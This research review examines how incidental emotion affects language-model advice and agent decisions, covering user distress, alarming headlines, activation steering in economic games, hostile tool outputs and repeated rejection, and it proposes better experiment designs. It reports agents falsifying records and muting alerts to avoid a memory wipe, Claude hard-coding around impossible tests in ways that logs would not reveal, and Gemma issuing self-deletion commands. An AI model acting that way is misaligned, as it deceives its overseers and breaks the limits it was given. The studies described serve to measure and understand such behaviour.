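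In the neutral version, the user gives the facts over several messages without emotion. The distressed version has the same facts and number of messages but adds expressions of burnout, loneliness or desperation. In both, the user then announces the decision, asks whether it's a good choice and demands to hear that it will be fine. A third version puts the facts in a single message, to check whether a longer conversation has an effect of its own. Six repetitions of each combination of model, scenario and version gave 324 conversations.

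Another model graded the replies without knowing which version they came from. It gave 0 to 4 points for each of four kinds of encouragement, which add up to *E*, and four kinds of warning, which add up to *W*:

$$\text{endorsement} = \frac{E + (16 - W)}{32} \times 100$$

Endorsement averaged 12.2 after the single message, 18.6 after the neutral conversation and 31.5 after the distressed one. The distressed average was 12.9 points higher than the neutral one (95% CI 6.1 to 19.7, d = 0.51). The smaller increase from the single message to the longer neutral conversation was not significant.

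| Model | Neutral | Distressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

A score of 50 means that encouragement and warnings balance, so only Gemini 2.5 Flash was more encouraging than discouraging. The other four models whose scores rose still advised against the plan on balance, but less firmly. However, this result depends on the grader. Two human graders ranked the replies in roughly the same order as the grading model but scored them about 24 points higher, which would put Gemini 3.1 Pro well above 50 too.

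The score also counts a supportive tone as endorsement. If a model gives a distressed user the same warnings in a much kinder tone, raising the tone item from 1 to 4, its score rises by 9.4 points, almost three-quarters of the average effect. Some of the average effect could therefore come from kindness. The scores for the individual warnings would show how much came from worse advice.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with no significant change (p = 0.44). That is weak evidence by itself, because each model had only 18 conversations per version, the same as the number of games Ho's agents had. But the confidence interval for Opus runs from a decrease of 8.1 points to an increase of 1.6, while the other models' scores rose by at least 10, so Opus did respond differently, at least in these three scenarios. In one reply, it suggested that the user might want agreement because they were exhausted,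 and it declined to give it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also looked unaffected by distress at first, because a technical fault had cut Gemini's replies short and left some of GPT-5.5's empty. Both models' scores rose after the researchers fixed the settings and collected the replies again.

The user's distress, however, is at least partly integral to the decision. Shin and colleagues kept what they call the objective facts constant, but burnout is also a fact. A user who says they can only breathe when they write has told the adviser something about how the office job is harming them, which bears on whether to leave it. The distress doesn't make 500 followers a better source of income, so a sensible adviser might become more sympathetic to quitting but no less worried about the plan. Desperation can also be a reason to slow down, and Opus seems to have treated it as one.

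The 12.9 points may therefore include a reasonable response to new information as well as any bias. If the user were upset about a friend's divorce before asking the same question, the emotion would be much less relevant to the answer. Advice also differs from action, because encouraging someone can be a way to comfort them. An agent choosing between two courier firms has nobody to comfort, so the tendency Shin and colleagues measured may not affect its choice.

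### Alarming news and trading agents

Trading agents take actions, and many of them read the news, some of which is written to alarm. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 63,926 Chinese headlines and found that 7.3% of finance headlines and 25.2% of health headlines used suspense, threats or several manipulative techniques at once.

But most of what a trading agent reads is relevant to its decisions, and the right response to bad news is often unclear. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) examined drops in large US stocks after bad news. Within 20 trading days, the stock had fallen a further 10% after 31.2% of the drops and had regained at least half of that day's loss after 47.0%. An agent's choice to sell or hold after a frightening headline therefore doesn't by itself show that it overreacted or ignored the evidence.

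In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had agents trade 56 large US stocks through replays of three periods, including the 2020 crash. The agents made decisions after every fifth trading day. To test the effect of the news, Wang ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash with the real headlines, with no news, and with headlines swapped between companies.

With the headlines, the agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held that had just had bad news, compared with 20.3% of their other stocks. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold 31.2% of the stocks with bad news, so they were evidently responding to the prices. In a run-by-run comparison, the headlines raised the selling rate by 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to +4.5, so a large effect on selling is unlikely. News of the 2020 crash also made little difference to the agents' losses, which were 16.6% with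 headlines and 15.9% without.

The headlines might still have affected how much the agents invested overall, but an average again hides opposite results. When Wang removed all news, Luna held 13.9 percentage points more of its money in stocks, while Gemini held 6.4 points less. News seems to have made Luna more cautious and Gemini bolder.

Another of Wang's experiments suggests that alarming wording wasn't what made Luna cautious. Wang removed the headlines but left a numerical news score and warning flags for events such as fraud investigations. If the wording had been holding Luna back, it should have invested more, but it kept 4.3 percentage points less of its money in stocks. The comparison isn't a clean test of tone, because headlines also contain facts that a score leaves out.

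False reports can have a much more drastic effect. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that three models sold an entire position after a single fake headline, and also after the fake press release that caused the share price of Emulex, an American company, to crash in 2000. Selling might well have been the right decision if the reports had been true, so the models' mistake was believing them without checking. A single report may have had so much more influence here because the models were deciding about one position, whereas the agents in the replays had price data and news for 56 stocks.

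Neither trading study tests carry-over. Even Wang's swapped headlines looked relevant, because each appeared under the name of the stock the agent was considering. A proper test would add distressing news unrelated to any of the stocks and compare its effect with that of a calm report of the same event. Such news is hard to find for a trading agent, because a war or an epidemic can affect almost any share price. It is much easier to find for an agent with a narrower job. For example, an earthquake on another continent is clearly irrelevant to booking meeting rooms.

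## Cooperation and bargaining under induced emotion

Many agents make decisions that affect another party, such as a supplier, a customer or another company's agent. Researchers study such decisions with simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the trust game, one player sends money to another in the hope of a return. In the ultimatum game, a responder can refuse a proposer's unfair offer, but then neither player gets anything.

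Human studies suggest that happiness makes people more cooperative and trusting, and that anger makes them less so. Sadness has little consistent effect on cooperation or trust but, like anger, seems to make people refuse unfair offers more often.

In *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity*, Liu, Chai and Yu (2016) compared six emotions using the same method. Before each offer in an ultimatum game, participants saw a photograph of a face, supposedly for a separate task of identifying its gender. In the first two experiments, with 83 and 68 participants, people refused 48% of unfair offers after neutral faces, 51% after sad or fearful faces, 52% after disgusted ones and 53% after angry ones. Happy and surprised faces made no significant difference.

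These effects are small. Fear and anger pushed people in the same direction, although the two are supposed to affect risk-taking differently. Liu and colleagues suggest that negative emotions in general draw attention to the bad side of an offer. Participants rated the emotions in the faces, not their own, so they may not have felt those emotions at all.

Other ways of inducing emotion give different results. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues review, disgusting pictures made people refuse more unfair offers, but a disgusting smell made them refuse fewer. Emotion may not be the main reason people refuse. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared the ultimatum game with a version in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. People refused much less often in that version, which suggests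 that they usually refuse in order to deny the proposer an unfair gain. A model that refuses more offers may therefore be applying a stricter standard of fairness rather than behaving like an angry person.

### Steering small models in nine tasks

An experiment from April 2026 tested how emotion affects such decisions in 23 small language models (up to about 4 billion parameters), including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi. The researchers built their scenarios from three sources. The first was Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayals between European powers. They searched match records for moments that resembled one of the standard games. For example, a moment counted as a trust game if one player became more vulnerable to another who could later return the favour.

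They also looked for turning points, such as a sudden military build-up, in StarCraft II, a video game about building and commanding armies. For the third source, a language model wrote workplace dilemmas for many occupations, with varying stakes and time pressure. Two of the researchers then checked whether the scenarios fitted the games they were meant to represent.

Each scenario called for a single decision, so the models weren't acting as agents, and none of the scenarios was a game of Diplomacy or StarCraft. Besides the three games above, the scenarios covered the stag hunt (whether to risk a joint effort or take a smaller, safe reward alone), the escalation game (whether to keep investing in a costly contest), a sealed-bid auction and a game about predicting other people's guesses. The trust and ultimatum games each have two roles, so there were nine tasks in total.

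To induce emotions, the researchers started with descriptions of events that ordinary people had written online. They kept descriptions for which at least 80% of other readers agreed on the emotion, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them in a uniform style. They then trained a classifier to predict the emotion from grammatical features alone, such as the proportion of nouns and verbs. It was right 27% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, so the grammar contained only a little information about the emotion. For models that accept images, they also generated pictures of the events.

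From this material, they calculated a direction for each of six emotions and used activation steering to add it at every token in the middle third of the model's layers. This differs from incidental emotion in a document because the descriptions weren't in the context when the model chose, and the steering acted on the decision as well as on everything before it. It is still closer to incidental emotion than Anthropic's preference experiment was, because that experiment attached emotions to particular options.

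It is unclear how well the directions captured the emotions. The researchers steered the Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to choose a label for their emotional state. At a strength of 1, steering toward anger made "anger" the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers. Steering toward happiness made the matching label most likely in 3 layers, and steering toward the other four emotions did so in none. The main experiment used strengths from 0.6 to 1.5 but steered many layers at once, so its effects were probably stronger. Even at much higher strengths, though, steering toward fear or disgust made the matching label most likely in at most 7 of the 88 layers.

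### How far choices moved, and in which direction

The researchers used two measures. Drift magnitude is how far the steered choices are from the unsteered ones, and aligned drift is how far they move in the direction expected of people:

$$\text{drift magnitude} = \text{average of } \frac{|y_e - y_0|}{R}$$

$$\text{aligned drift} = \text{average of } \frac{d\,(y_e - y_0)}{R}$$

Here $y_0$ is the choice without steering, $y_e$ is the choice with emotion *e*, and *R* is the distance between the lowest and highest possible choices. *d* is 1 if the emotion is expected to raise the choice, −1 if it is expected to lower it, and 0 if there is no clear expectation.

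Suppose a model can send between $0 and $10 in a trust game, and sends $5 in each of four scenarios without steering. When steered toward anger, it sends $2, $3, $8 and $4. Angry people should send less, so *d* is −1, and the measures are:

$$\text{drift magnitude} = \frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 1}{4 \times 10} = 0.225$$

$$\text{aligned drift} = \frac{3 + 2 - 3 + 1}{4 \times 10} = 0.075$$

The model's four choices moved by an average of 22.5% of the possible range. One moved in the opposite direction from human choices, so the average net movement in the human direction was only 7.5% of the range.

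The direction in which each emotion shifts people's choices is itself uncertain. The researchers reviewed experiments on people to set the expected direction for each emotion in each game, and relied on the appraisal-tendency framework where the evidence was thin or mixed. A model can therefore be scored as human-like for matching a theory that human behavior fits only inconsistently.

Studies also disagree about how fear and disgust affect human responders. The researchers expected both emotions to make responders refuse more offers, as Liu and colleagues found. An earlier comparison of models with people, by Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024) in *EAI*, lists both as making human responders accept more. The same change in a model's behaviour would therefore count as human-like in one study and not in the other.

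### The control with random directions

The researchers also steered the models in a random direction to find out how much of the drift was due to emotion. The table gives averages over all nine tasks for five of the models, which reasoned step by step before choosing.

| Model | Drift, emotions | Drift, random | Aligned drift, emotions | Aligned drift, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
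| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.297 | 0.305 | 0.021 | −0.004 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Random steering moved choices about as far as emotional steering did, so most of the movement isn't specific to emotion. In Qwen2.5-3B, random steering moved choices slightly further. Without step-by-step reasoning, that model's choices drifted less, but still by similar amounts, 0.203 under emotional steering and 0.211 under random steering.

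Without the control, Qwen2.5-3B's drift of 0.297 would look like a strong emotional influence. Coda-Forno and colleagues found a similar problem by including neutral paragraphs in their test of biased answers.

With step-by-step reasoning, the control's random drift was higher than the emotional drift in all 23 models, always by between 0.005 and 0.008, although the emotional drift ranged from 0.126 to 0.393. This is odd because separate measurements of such different models would normally produce a more variable gap. The control is important enough that another group should repeat it.

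The researchers also repeated the experiment on the three Qwen2.5 models with some randomness in how the models chose their words. In 256 of 378 combinations of model, game, emotion and strength, the steered choices differed significantly from the unsteered ones. This shows that the effects of steering aren't limited to one way of generating answers. Because the comparison was only with unsteered choices, it can't show that emotion, rather than steering in general, caused the effects.

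Aligned drift is better evidence about emotion. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was 0.021 for emotional steering and −0.004 for random steering, and most other models showed a similar difference. In some models, it also increased with steering strength. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, it rose from 0.050 at a strength of 0.6 to 0.090 at 1.5. The emotion directions therefore probably have some effect of their own.

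But that effect, an aligned drift of 0.021, is only about 7% of Qwen2.5-3B's total drift. The share is low partly because choices under an emotion with no expected direction count towards total drift but never towards aligned drift. This can't explain the similar results for random steering, though.

Despite these results, the effect of emotional steering can depend on the emotion. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, steering a much larger model with "desperate" and "calm" changed its behaviour in opposite directions. A small model may have less stable preferences, so that any steering disturbs its choices.

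### Refusing offers and escalating contests

Agreement with people was clearest for responders in the ultimatum game. Qwen2.5-0.5B had an aligned drift of 0.320 out of a total drift of 0.472, and Zamba2-2.7B had 0.338 out of 0.481, so most of the drift in both models was in the expected direction. This task also accounts for much of the overall agreement. Without it, Qwen2.5-0.5B's average aligned drift would fall from 0.061 to 0.029.

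However, a model can easily match human behavior in the ultimatum game. All four negative emotions are expected to make people refuse more offers, so a model would score well if it refused more whenever something disturbed its activations. To match people in the escalation game, a model must respond differently to fear and anger, because angry people are expected to keep going and frightened people to back down.

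The random control is some evidence that disturbance isn't the whole explanation. If random steering had produced an aligned drift of 0.320 in the ultimatum game, that task alone would have added about 0.036 to Qwen2.5-0.5B's nine-task average, but the actual average was 0.008. Other tasks could have cancelled out part of a larger effect, so a comparison within the ultimatum game would be more convincing.

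The result also varied by model and by whether the model reasoned before answering. Phi-4-mini had an aligned drift of 0.343 in this task when it answered directly, but only 0.038 when it reasoned first. The Gemma models changed their choices about as much as other models but showed almost no agreement with people in any game.

The researchers describe some models as reversing the human pattern in the escalation game. Qwen2.5-0.5B had an aligned drift of −0.014 and InternVL3-1B had −0.015. "Reversing" is a strong word for a net movement of about 1.5% of the possible range. Qwen2.5-0.5B's total drift was 0.424, so steering changed its choices a great deal, but with almost no overall tendency to match or oppose people. An average near zero could also result from a human-like response to anger offsetting the opposite response to fear. Either way, the small models didn't resemble people in this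 game as they had in the ultimatum game.

### Anger at the other player and anger from elsewhere

The steering experiment can't show whether anger with an outside cause affects an agent in the same way as anger at the other player, because adding a direction to every token doesn't give the anger a cause. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022), a study of people playing the prisoner's dilemma, distinguishes feelings caused by the partner's actions and expressions from feelings caused by an event outside the game.

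Anger at the partner is often integral to the decision, since a supplier's broken promise is a good reason to trust that supplier less. If an unrelated firm broke the promise, any loss of trust in the supplier would be carry-over.

People seem to respond differently to emotion caused by an opponent than to emotion from an outside source. Mozikov and colleagues cite an experiment in which disgust at the opponent made people offer less in the ultimatum game, while disgust from an outside source did not. Another study they cite suggests that outside disgust may even make people more generous. The target of an emotion can matter too. According to *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, a study of facial expressions in bargaining, negotiators conceded more when the other side expressed anger at their offer, but not when the anger was directed at them personally.

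Mozikov and colleagues designed their experiments on language models with this contrast in mind. Before the game, they prompted models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA 2 with an emotion that had no stated cause, was attributed to the other player, or was attributed to something outside the game. Comparing the last two conditions could show whether anger from outside the game has the same effect as anger at the opponent, but the paper's main results give one direction of effect for each emotion and don't separate the causes.

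Even with separate results, a stronger effect from a prompt that blames the other player could come from what the prompt tells the model about that player, rather than from the emotion. The model may also be playing the role of an angry person, as in Tak and colleagues' gambling experiment.

More recent experiments in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) test the effects of the other player's emotions more thoroughly. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted opponents. After each round, the model saw the result and an uncaptioned picture of the opponent's face. Because the models saw each result before choosing again, the task is closer to an agent's work than the steering experiment was, although they had no tools.

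A cooperative opponent looked happy when both players had cooperated and regretful after exploiting the model, while a competitive opponent looked happy after exploiting it and regretful when both had cooperated. Because the same expression could mean opposite things, the models had to interpret it in light of what had just happened. In an analysis that combined the three models with earlier human players, the cooperation rate was 54.6% with cooperative expressions and 43.6% with competitive ones.

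Some of that difference could still come from seeing more happy faces. When both sides kept cooperating, the cooperative opponent kept smiling and the competitive one kept looking regretful. De Melo and colleagues also collected explanations in separate runs, in which the models generally mentioned the opponent's expressions along with its reputation and moves. This suggests that the models used the expressions as evidence about the opponent, although a model's account of its own reasons isn't always accurate.

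The effect of the expressions varied between models. De Melo and colleagues measured it with partial eta squared, which compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left unexplained, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.114 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-4o, 0.012 for Claude 3.5 and 0.015 for people. The opponent's strategy had a larger effect on all three models (0.318 to 0.957). Newer models that reason before answering (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied more on strategy and reputation, and responded to emotion only under some conditions.

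These results show that models can respond to an opponent's emotions, which is reasonable when the emotions reveal what the opponent wants. The experiments don't test carry-over, because the expressions always concerned the game. *B3Emo* (Stepin, Mozikov and colleagues, 2026) compares models that hid their emotions, showed them openly or used them to manipulate the other player. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated little with each other and more with people, but these comparisons also don't separate emotions caused by outside events from those caused by the other player's behaviour.

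A direct test would give an agent the same insulting message from either the proposer it is about to deal with or a stranger, with a matched neutral message from each as a control. Suppose the agent refuses 40% of unfair offers after either neutral message, 60% after the proposer's insult and 46% after the stranger's. The 6-point rise after the stranger's insult would be carry-over if the offers were the same and the stranger had no connection with the proposer. The 20-point rise after the proposer's insult might include some carry-over, but it might also be a sensible response to someone who has shown hostility.

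## Hostile tool outputs and repeated failure

Agents get far more replies from software than from bargaining partners, and many of those replies report failures, such as a failed test, an empty search result, or an order rejected by a payment system. Most of these messages are dry, but a tool can also return text that an angry person wrote, such as a reviewer's comments on the agent's code. People might call an output hostile because it contains bad news, blocks the agent's action, or is rude. Bad news and obstacles are good reasons for an agent to change course, but rudeness usually isn't.

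### One error message, three parts

Suppose a purchasing agent submits an order for $12,000 to a payment system with a limit of $10,000. The system's reply contains a fact, which is that the order is $2,000 over the limit. It also has a degree of strictness, since the system can let the order through with a warning or block it, and it has a tone. Strictness and tone can vary separately while the fact stays the same:

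| | Neutral tone | Hostile tone |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "This order is $2,000 over the limit. It will go ahead." | "Can't you read? This order is $2,000 over the limit. It will go ahead." |
| Block | "This order is $2,000 over the limit. It will not go ahead." | "Can't you read? This order is $2,000 over the limit. It will not go ahead." |

The fact can also change while the other two stay the same. If the neutral block read "This supplier has closed its account. The order will not go ahead," the agent should look for another supplier instead of placing a smaller order. An insult from a payment system contains no information about the order.

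An experiment that changes two things at once can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the agent later tries another order over the limit in 30% of runs after the neutral warning, 36% after the hostile warning, 10% after the neutral block and 16% after the hostile block. Hostility raises the rate by 6 points for both warnings and blocks. But researchers who compared only the neutral warning with the hostile block would see the rate fall from 30% to 16%, and might conclude that hostility makes agents more careful.

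### Warnings and refusals

This problem affects the most relevant study of feedback to agents, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents dilemmas in which breaking the rules would help a company or keep the agent running. In one, a security agent discovers a large data theft at a company that hopes to renew a $1.2 billion contract. The agent can report the theft or falsify the records. Each agent had three tools for following the rules and three for breaking them. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the replies to the agent's actions. The misalignment rate is the share of runs that ended with a rule-breaking action.

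The researchers varied how the environment responded when an agent used a rule-breaking tool. The last column shows an earlier run of the same comparison.

| Response to rule-breaking tools | Does the tool work? | Misalignment rate | Earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle prompts and minor concerns | Yes | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Severe questioning, explicit warnings and audit alerts | Yes | 70.3% | 90.8% |
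| Permission errors | No | 64.1% | 79.7% |

Strictness and tone both differ between the top and bottom rows, so the drop from 98.7% to 64.1% can't show their separate effects. The tools worked under both gentle and severe warnings, so blocking can't explain the 28.4-point drop between the top and middle rows. The harsher tone might explain it, but so might the information in the warnings, since an agent that sets off an audit alert learns that it may be caught. Refusal lowered the rate by another 6.2 points, although a permission error is probably less hostile in tone than severe questioning.

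These differences weren't stable. In the earlier run, severe warnings lowered the rate by only 2.7 points and refusal by a further 11.1. Wang and colleagues attribute disagreements between their two runs to the different baseline settings. That makes sense for the other factors they varied but not for feedback, because each run covered all three levels with the other settings apparently unchanged. The model in these runs, Qwen3-235B, also had a rate of 86.4% under severe warnings in the paper's main comparison of ten models. Three results of 70.3%, 86.4% and 90.8% for what should be the same condition suggest that something else affected the rate. Only the order of the three levels was consistent, with gentler feedback leading to more rule-breaking.

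It is also unclear how much of the effect came from reading the feedback. A run ended as soon as the agent chose the final rule-breaking tool, before the environment replied, so an agent that chose it on its first turn never received feedback. The paper's appendix describes the instructions for each condition as part of the agent's prompt. If those instructions included the rules for feedback, an agent could have known in advance that its attempts would fail or set off an alert.

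The agents' goals encouraged rule-breaking too. The standard prompt told the agent to put a company's interests first, even if this meant bypassing restrictions. Softening the goal lowered the misalignment rate from 70.3% to 44.2%, a larger difference than that between severe warnings and refusal. The high rates therefore partly reflect obedience, and a model less inclined to obey such instructions might respond to feedback differently. GPT-5.1 broke the rules in only 22.4% of runs in the main comparison.

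An agent can escalate its misconduct even after a politely worded refusal. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B manages an investment fund whose losses have passed the limit that triggers a wipe of the agent's memory. It reclassifies an asset to hide the loss, then tries to mute the alerts. The system rejects the attempt to mute them with a dry error message and flags the discrepancy for an audit. The agent then commits the false figures permanently. In its written reasoning, it treats the error as an obstacle to its goal of staying in operation. It may have acted out of desperation, or it may just have moved on to the next step of a plan.

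### Tests that no honest solution can pass

In a coding experiment at Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues examined what happens inside a model after this kind of neutral refusal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. Claude worked as an agent, writing code, running the tests, reading the results and trying again. The results reported only success or failure, so hostile wording played no part.

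One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers. A test with 100,000 numbers allowed 0.0001 seconds, but Python's built-in function, which is already very fast, took about 0.0005. The lists in the tests all happened to increase in equal steps, so a formula could give their sums almost instantly:

$$\text{sum} = \frac{n}{2}(\text{first} + \text{last})$$

Here *n* is the number of items. Claude could cheat by checking that a few numbers were evenly spaced and then applying the formula. In one transcript, the function it wrote checked only the first ten numbers. If a list ran from 0 to 99 but had 999 in place of 10, the function would return 4,950 instead of the correct 5,939, with no error message.

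The researchers tracked the activity of the "desperate" vector throughout. In the transcript they describe in detail, it was low while Claude read the task and made its first attempt. It rose when a test failed, rose further after the second failure, and stayed high as Claude looked for another approach. It rose most sharply when Claude considered detecting the pattern in the lists. It fell when the cheating solution passed, partly returned while Claude checked the solution again, and then fell again.

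This is only one transcript, and each failure leaves even an honest programmer with fewer options. Claude might have cheated because it had run out of other ideas, and the "desperate" vector might only have reflected that situation. To test whether the vector influenced the cheating, the researchers used activation steering on seven tasks of this kind.

Claude cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers steered it away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and in about 70% when they steered it toward "desperate" at the same strength. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with Claude cheating in about 65% of attempts when they suppressed it and about 10% when they strengthened it. The paper describes the increase from 5% to 70% as fourteen-fold, but this compares steering in opposite directions, not steered behaviour with normal behaviour.

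The change from normal behavior is clearer in the list task, where Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering. At a strength of 0.05, steering toward "desperate" or away from "calm" raised the rate to 100%, and steering in the opposite directions lowered it to zero. That strength is a tenth of the one used in the experiment on Claude's preferences, so the effects didn't require very strong steering.

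The most informative result for ordinary agents is that cheating fell to zero when Claude was steered away from "desperate". This steering removed some of the activity already present as Claude worked, whereas steering toward an emotion may produce effects that ordinary text couldn't. The result supports the idea that the rise in "desperate" activity after failed tests contributes to cheating. It isn't conclusive, because the steering might also have made Claude more willing to give up, and a model that gives up sooner has less reason to cheat.

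When the researchers suppressed "calm", Claude wrote in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. But when they strengthened "desperate", it could cheat while its reasoning stayed orderly and showed no obvious emotion, so someone searching its logs for signs of distress would have missed the cheating.

Ordinary tool outputs can also coincide with activity along other emotion vectors. In transcripts from Claude's training, Sofroniew and colleagues found "frustrated" active when a graphical interface didn't respond as expected, and "panicked" active when a search for a user returned no results. They also report that "desperate" became active in a long coding session when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. But they selected the training examples from transcripts with unusually high activity, and most of that activity came from emotional text that Claude was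 reading or had to write for the task. In the search example, Claude had written "Oh no!" after seeing the result, so the activity may partly reflect its own words. We therefore can't tell from these examples how often an empty search result has such an effect.

### Rejection after rejection

Other models show obvious distress when they fail repeatedly. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions and rejected their answers up to seven times in a row. Some of the number puzzles had no solution. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or more meant strong negative emotion, such as a model calling its performance horrible.

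In the longest conversations, where the user's rejections were neutral, Google's Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or more in over 70% of runs. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini models also showed distress but remained coherent, while Gemma's text sometimes became completely incoherent. For the other families, including Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen, less than 1% of runs reached 5.

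The difference seems to come from how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Soligo and colleagues had three models, each with and without this later training, continue the same partly written answers. When the opening was neutral, Gemma became strongly frustrated in 6% of continuations with the training and 2% without it. The trained versions of Qwen and OLMo, a third open model, never did. Learning from human writing therefore doesn't inevitably make a model frustrated when it is rejected.

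The scores measure wording, which doesn't always match behaviour, as the steered Claude shows. An apologetic model might still do its job properly. Soligo and colleagues also cite press reports of Gemini deleting an entire coding project after what looked like a crisis of self-worth. Such an incident can't establish that the self-criticism caused the deletion, because repeated failure could have led to both.

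In a follow-up experiment, *Gemma Gets Help* (2026), Shah extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma 3 27B that it could issue a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. With neutral rejections, it had issued the command by turn 20 in 49% of conversations about maths puzzles and 36% of those based on ordinary user requests. It almost never did so when the user accepted its answers and moved on, so the offer alone wasn't enough to produce the behaviour. But the instruction explicitly connected frustration with deletion, so the model may have been completing a story that the prompt had begun.

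Shah also varied the tone of the rejections, which provides the most direct evidence here on hostility. When the rejections were insults such as "Are you stupid?", Gemma's frustration levelled off earlier and at a lower level than when they were a plain "that's not right, try again". Gemma also blamed the user more and itself less. For this model, the frustration evidently came from repeated rejection, and rudeness did not add to it.

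Encouragement had a larger effect. Telling Gemma "Great effort! You're getting closer!" while still rejecting its answers cut self-deletion on the maths puzzles to roughly a quarter. However, this message changes the information Gemma receives as well as the tone, because a model that believes it is getting closer has a reason to continue. A cleaner test would use only "Great effort!", without reporting any progress.

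Among conversations that lasted all 20 turns, those with encouragement ended with higher average frustration than those with neutral rejections. Shah suggests that encouragement suppresses the signs of frustration until they emerge more intensely. A simpler explanation is that more of the frustrated conversations lasted to turn 20 with encouragement. With neutral rejections, about half of the conversations had ended in self-deletion by then, and these were probably the most frustrated ones. If encouragement kept similar conversations going, they would raise the final average even if encouragement made no individual conversation worse.

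These conversations were also with a user, so they didn't test how agents respond to tool outputs. Models learn to treat users as people with wishes and authority, so "try again" from a user may affect them differently than a failed test. Claude's response to failed tests suggests that software can have a similar effect, but Claude is a different model, and the researchers measured its internal activity rather than its wording.

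### Failure at one task and choices in the next

The main objection to treating any of this as carry-over is that the failure was part of the task at hand. Claude's tests checked the code it was writing, the warnings concerned what the agents were about to do, and the user was rejecting Gemma's own answers, so emotion about any of these would be integral rather than incidental.

The experiments are still relevant to agents that move between tasks, because failed attempts can stay in an agent's context after a task ends. Whether those attempts would influence an unrelated decision depends partly on what sustains the emotional response. Shah took conversations in which Gemma was already frustrated and rewrote its earlier replies to be calm, without changing the facts in them. When the rejections resumed, strong frustration returned within five to seven turns. Rewriting the replies to contain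 positive self-talk didn't prevent this either.

Shah concludes that the situation regenerates the frustration and that the conversation history doesn't store it. If so, the frustration might fade quickly once the agent starts something else. But the experiment only shows that frustration can return without the frustrated replies. The user's earlier rejections were still in the context and new ones kept arriving, so either could have brought it back. Separating the two explanations would require a test in which the new rejections stop.

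An unrelated task after the failures would provide that break, but the choice of task matters. Suppose an agent has failed the same programming test eight times. Those failures are evidence about its ability, so extra caution is sensible if it must next decide whether to release another piece of its own code without review. They would be irrelevant if it had to choose between two courier firms instead. Even with the courier task, comparing this agent with one that passed its tests would not separate the effect of the failures from that of any rudeness in the messages reporting them. To measure the effect of rudeness alone, both agents would have to fail the same test eight times, one with plain error messages and the other with insults, before choosing a courier.

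## How to test an agent for emotional influence

A researcher can run a small test of emotional influence by giving one group of agents plain error messages and another group insults, then asking both to choose a courier. A full test also needs a choice with a clear best answer, several kinds of control passage, and far more than the 18 runs per condition in Ho and colleagues' card game.

### Setting up the choice

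The first step is to choose a task with a clear right answer. Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example has instructions to maximise average savings, and must choose between a sure saving of $8,000 and a 35% chance of saving $20,000, which is worth $7,000 on average. The instructions settle how much risk the company wants to take, so the sure saving is the right choice and the agent has no good reason to gamble.

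The agent also has to make the wrong choice, which is to gamble, some of the time. If it never gambles, the experimenter can't see the effect of a passage that makes it more cautious, and may miss the effect of one that makes it slightly bolder. The experimenter can do trial runs with an emotionally neutral email in the context and adjust the odds until the agent gambles in about 20% of them.

Cues have more influence when little else separates the options. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABxLab, software that intercepts a web page and changes its text before an agent reads it. In the experiments, an agent compared two products in separate browser tabs and put one in the shopping cart. Adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" made GPT-5 13 percentage points more likely to choose that product. The effect was 22 points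 when the two products had the same rating, and 53 points when they also had the same price. Matching the ratings required new pairs of products, which may explain part of the increase from 13 to 22 points, but the test with matching prices used those same pairs.

The emotional passage should arrive as it would at work, for example in an unrelated email that appears when the agent searches the company's mailbox for quotes. Software like ABxLab could change the body of that email without changing anything else. If the agent could choose whether to open the email, it might skip one headed "Terrible news", and leaving out those runs would make the two groups hard to compare. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the agent's state just before the mailbox returns the email and starting every run from there.

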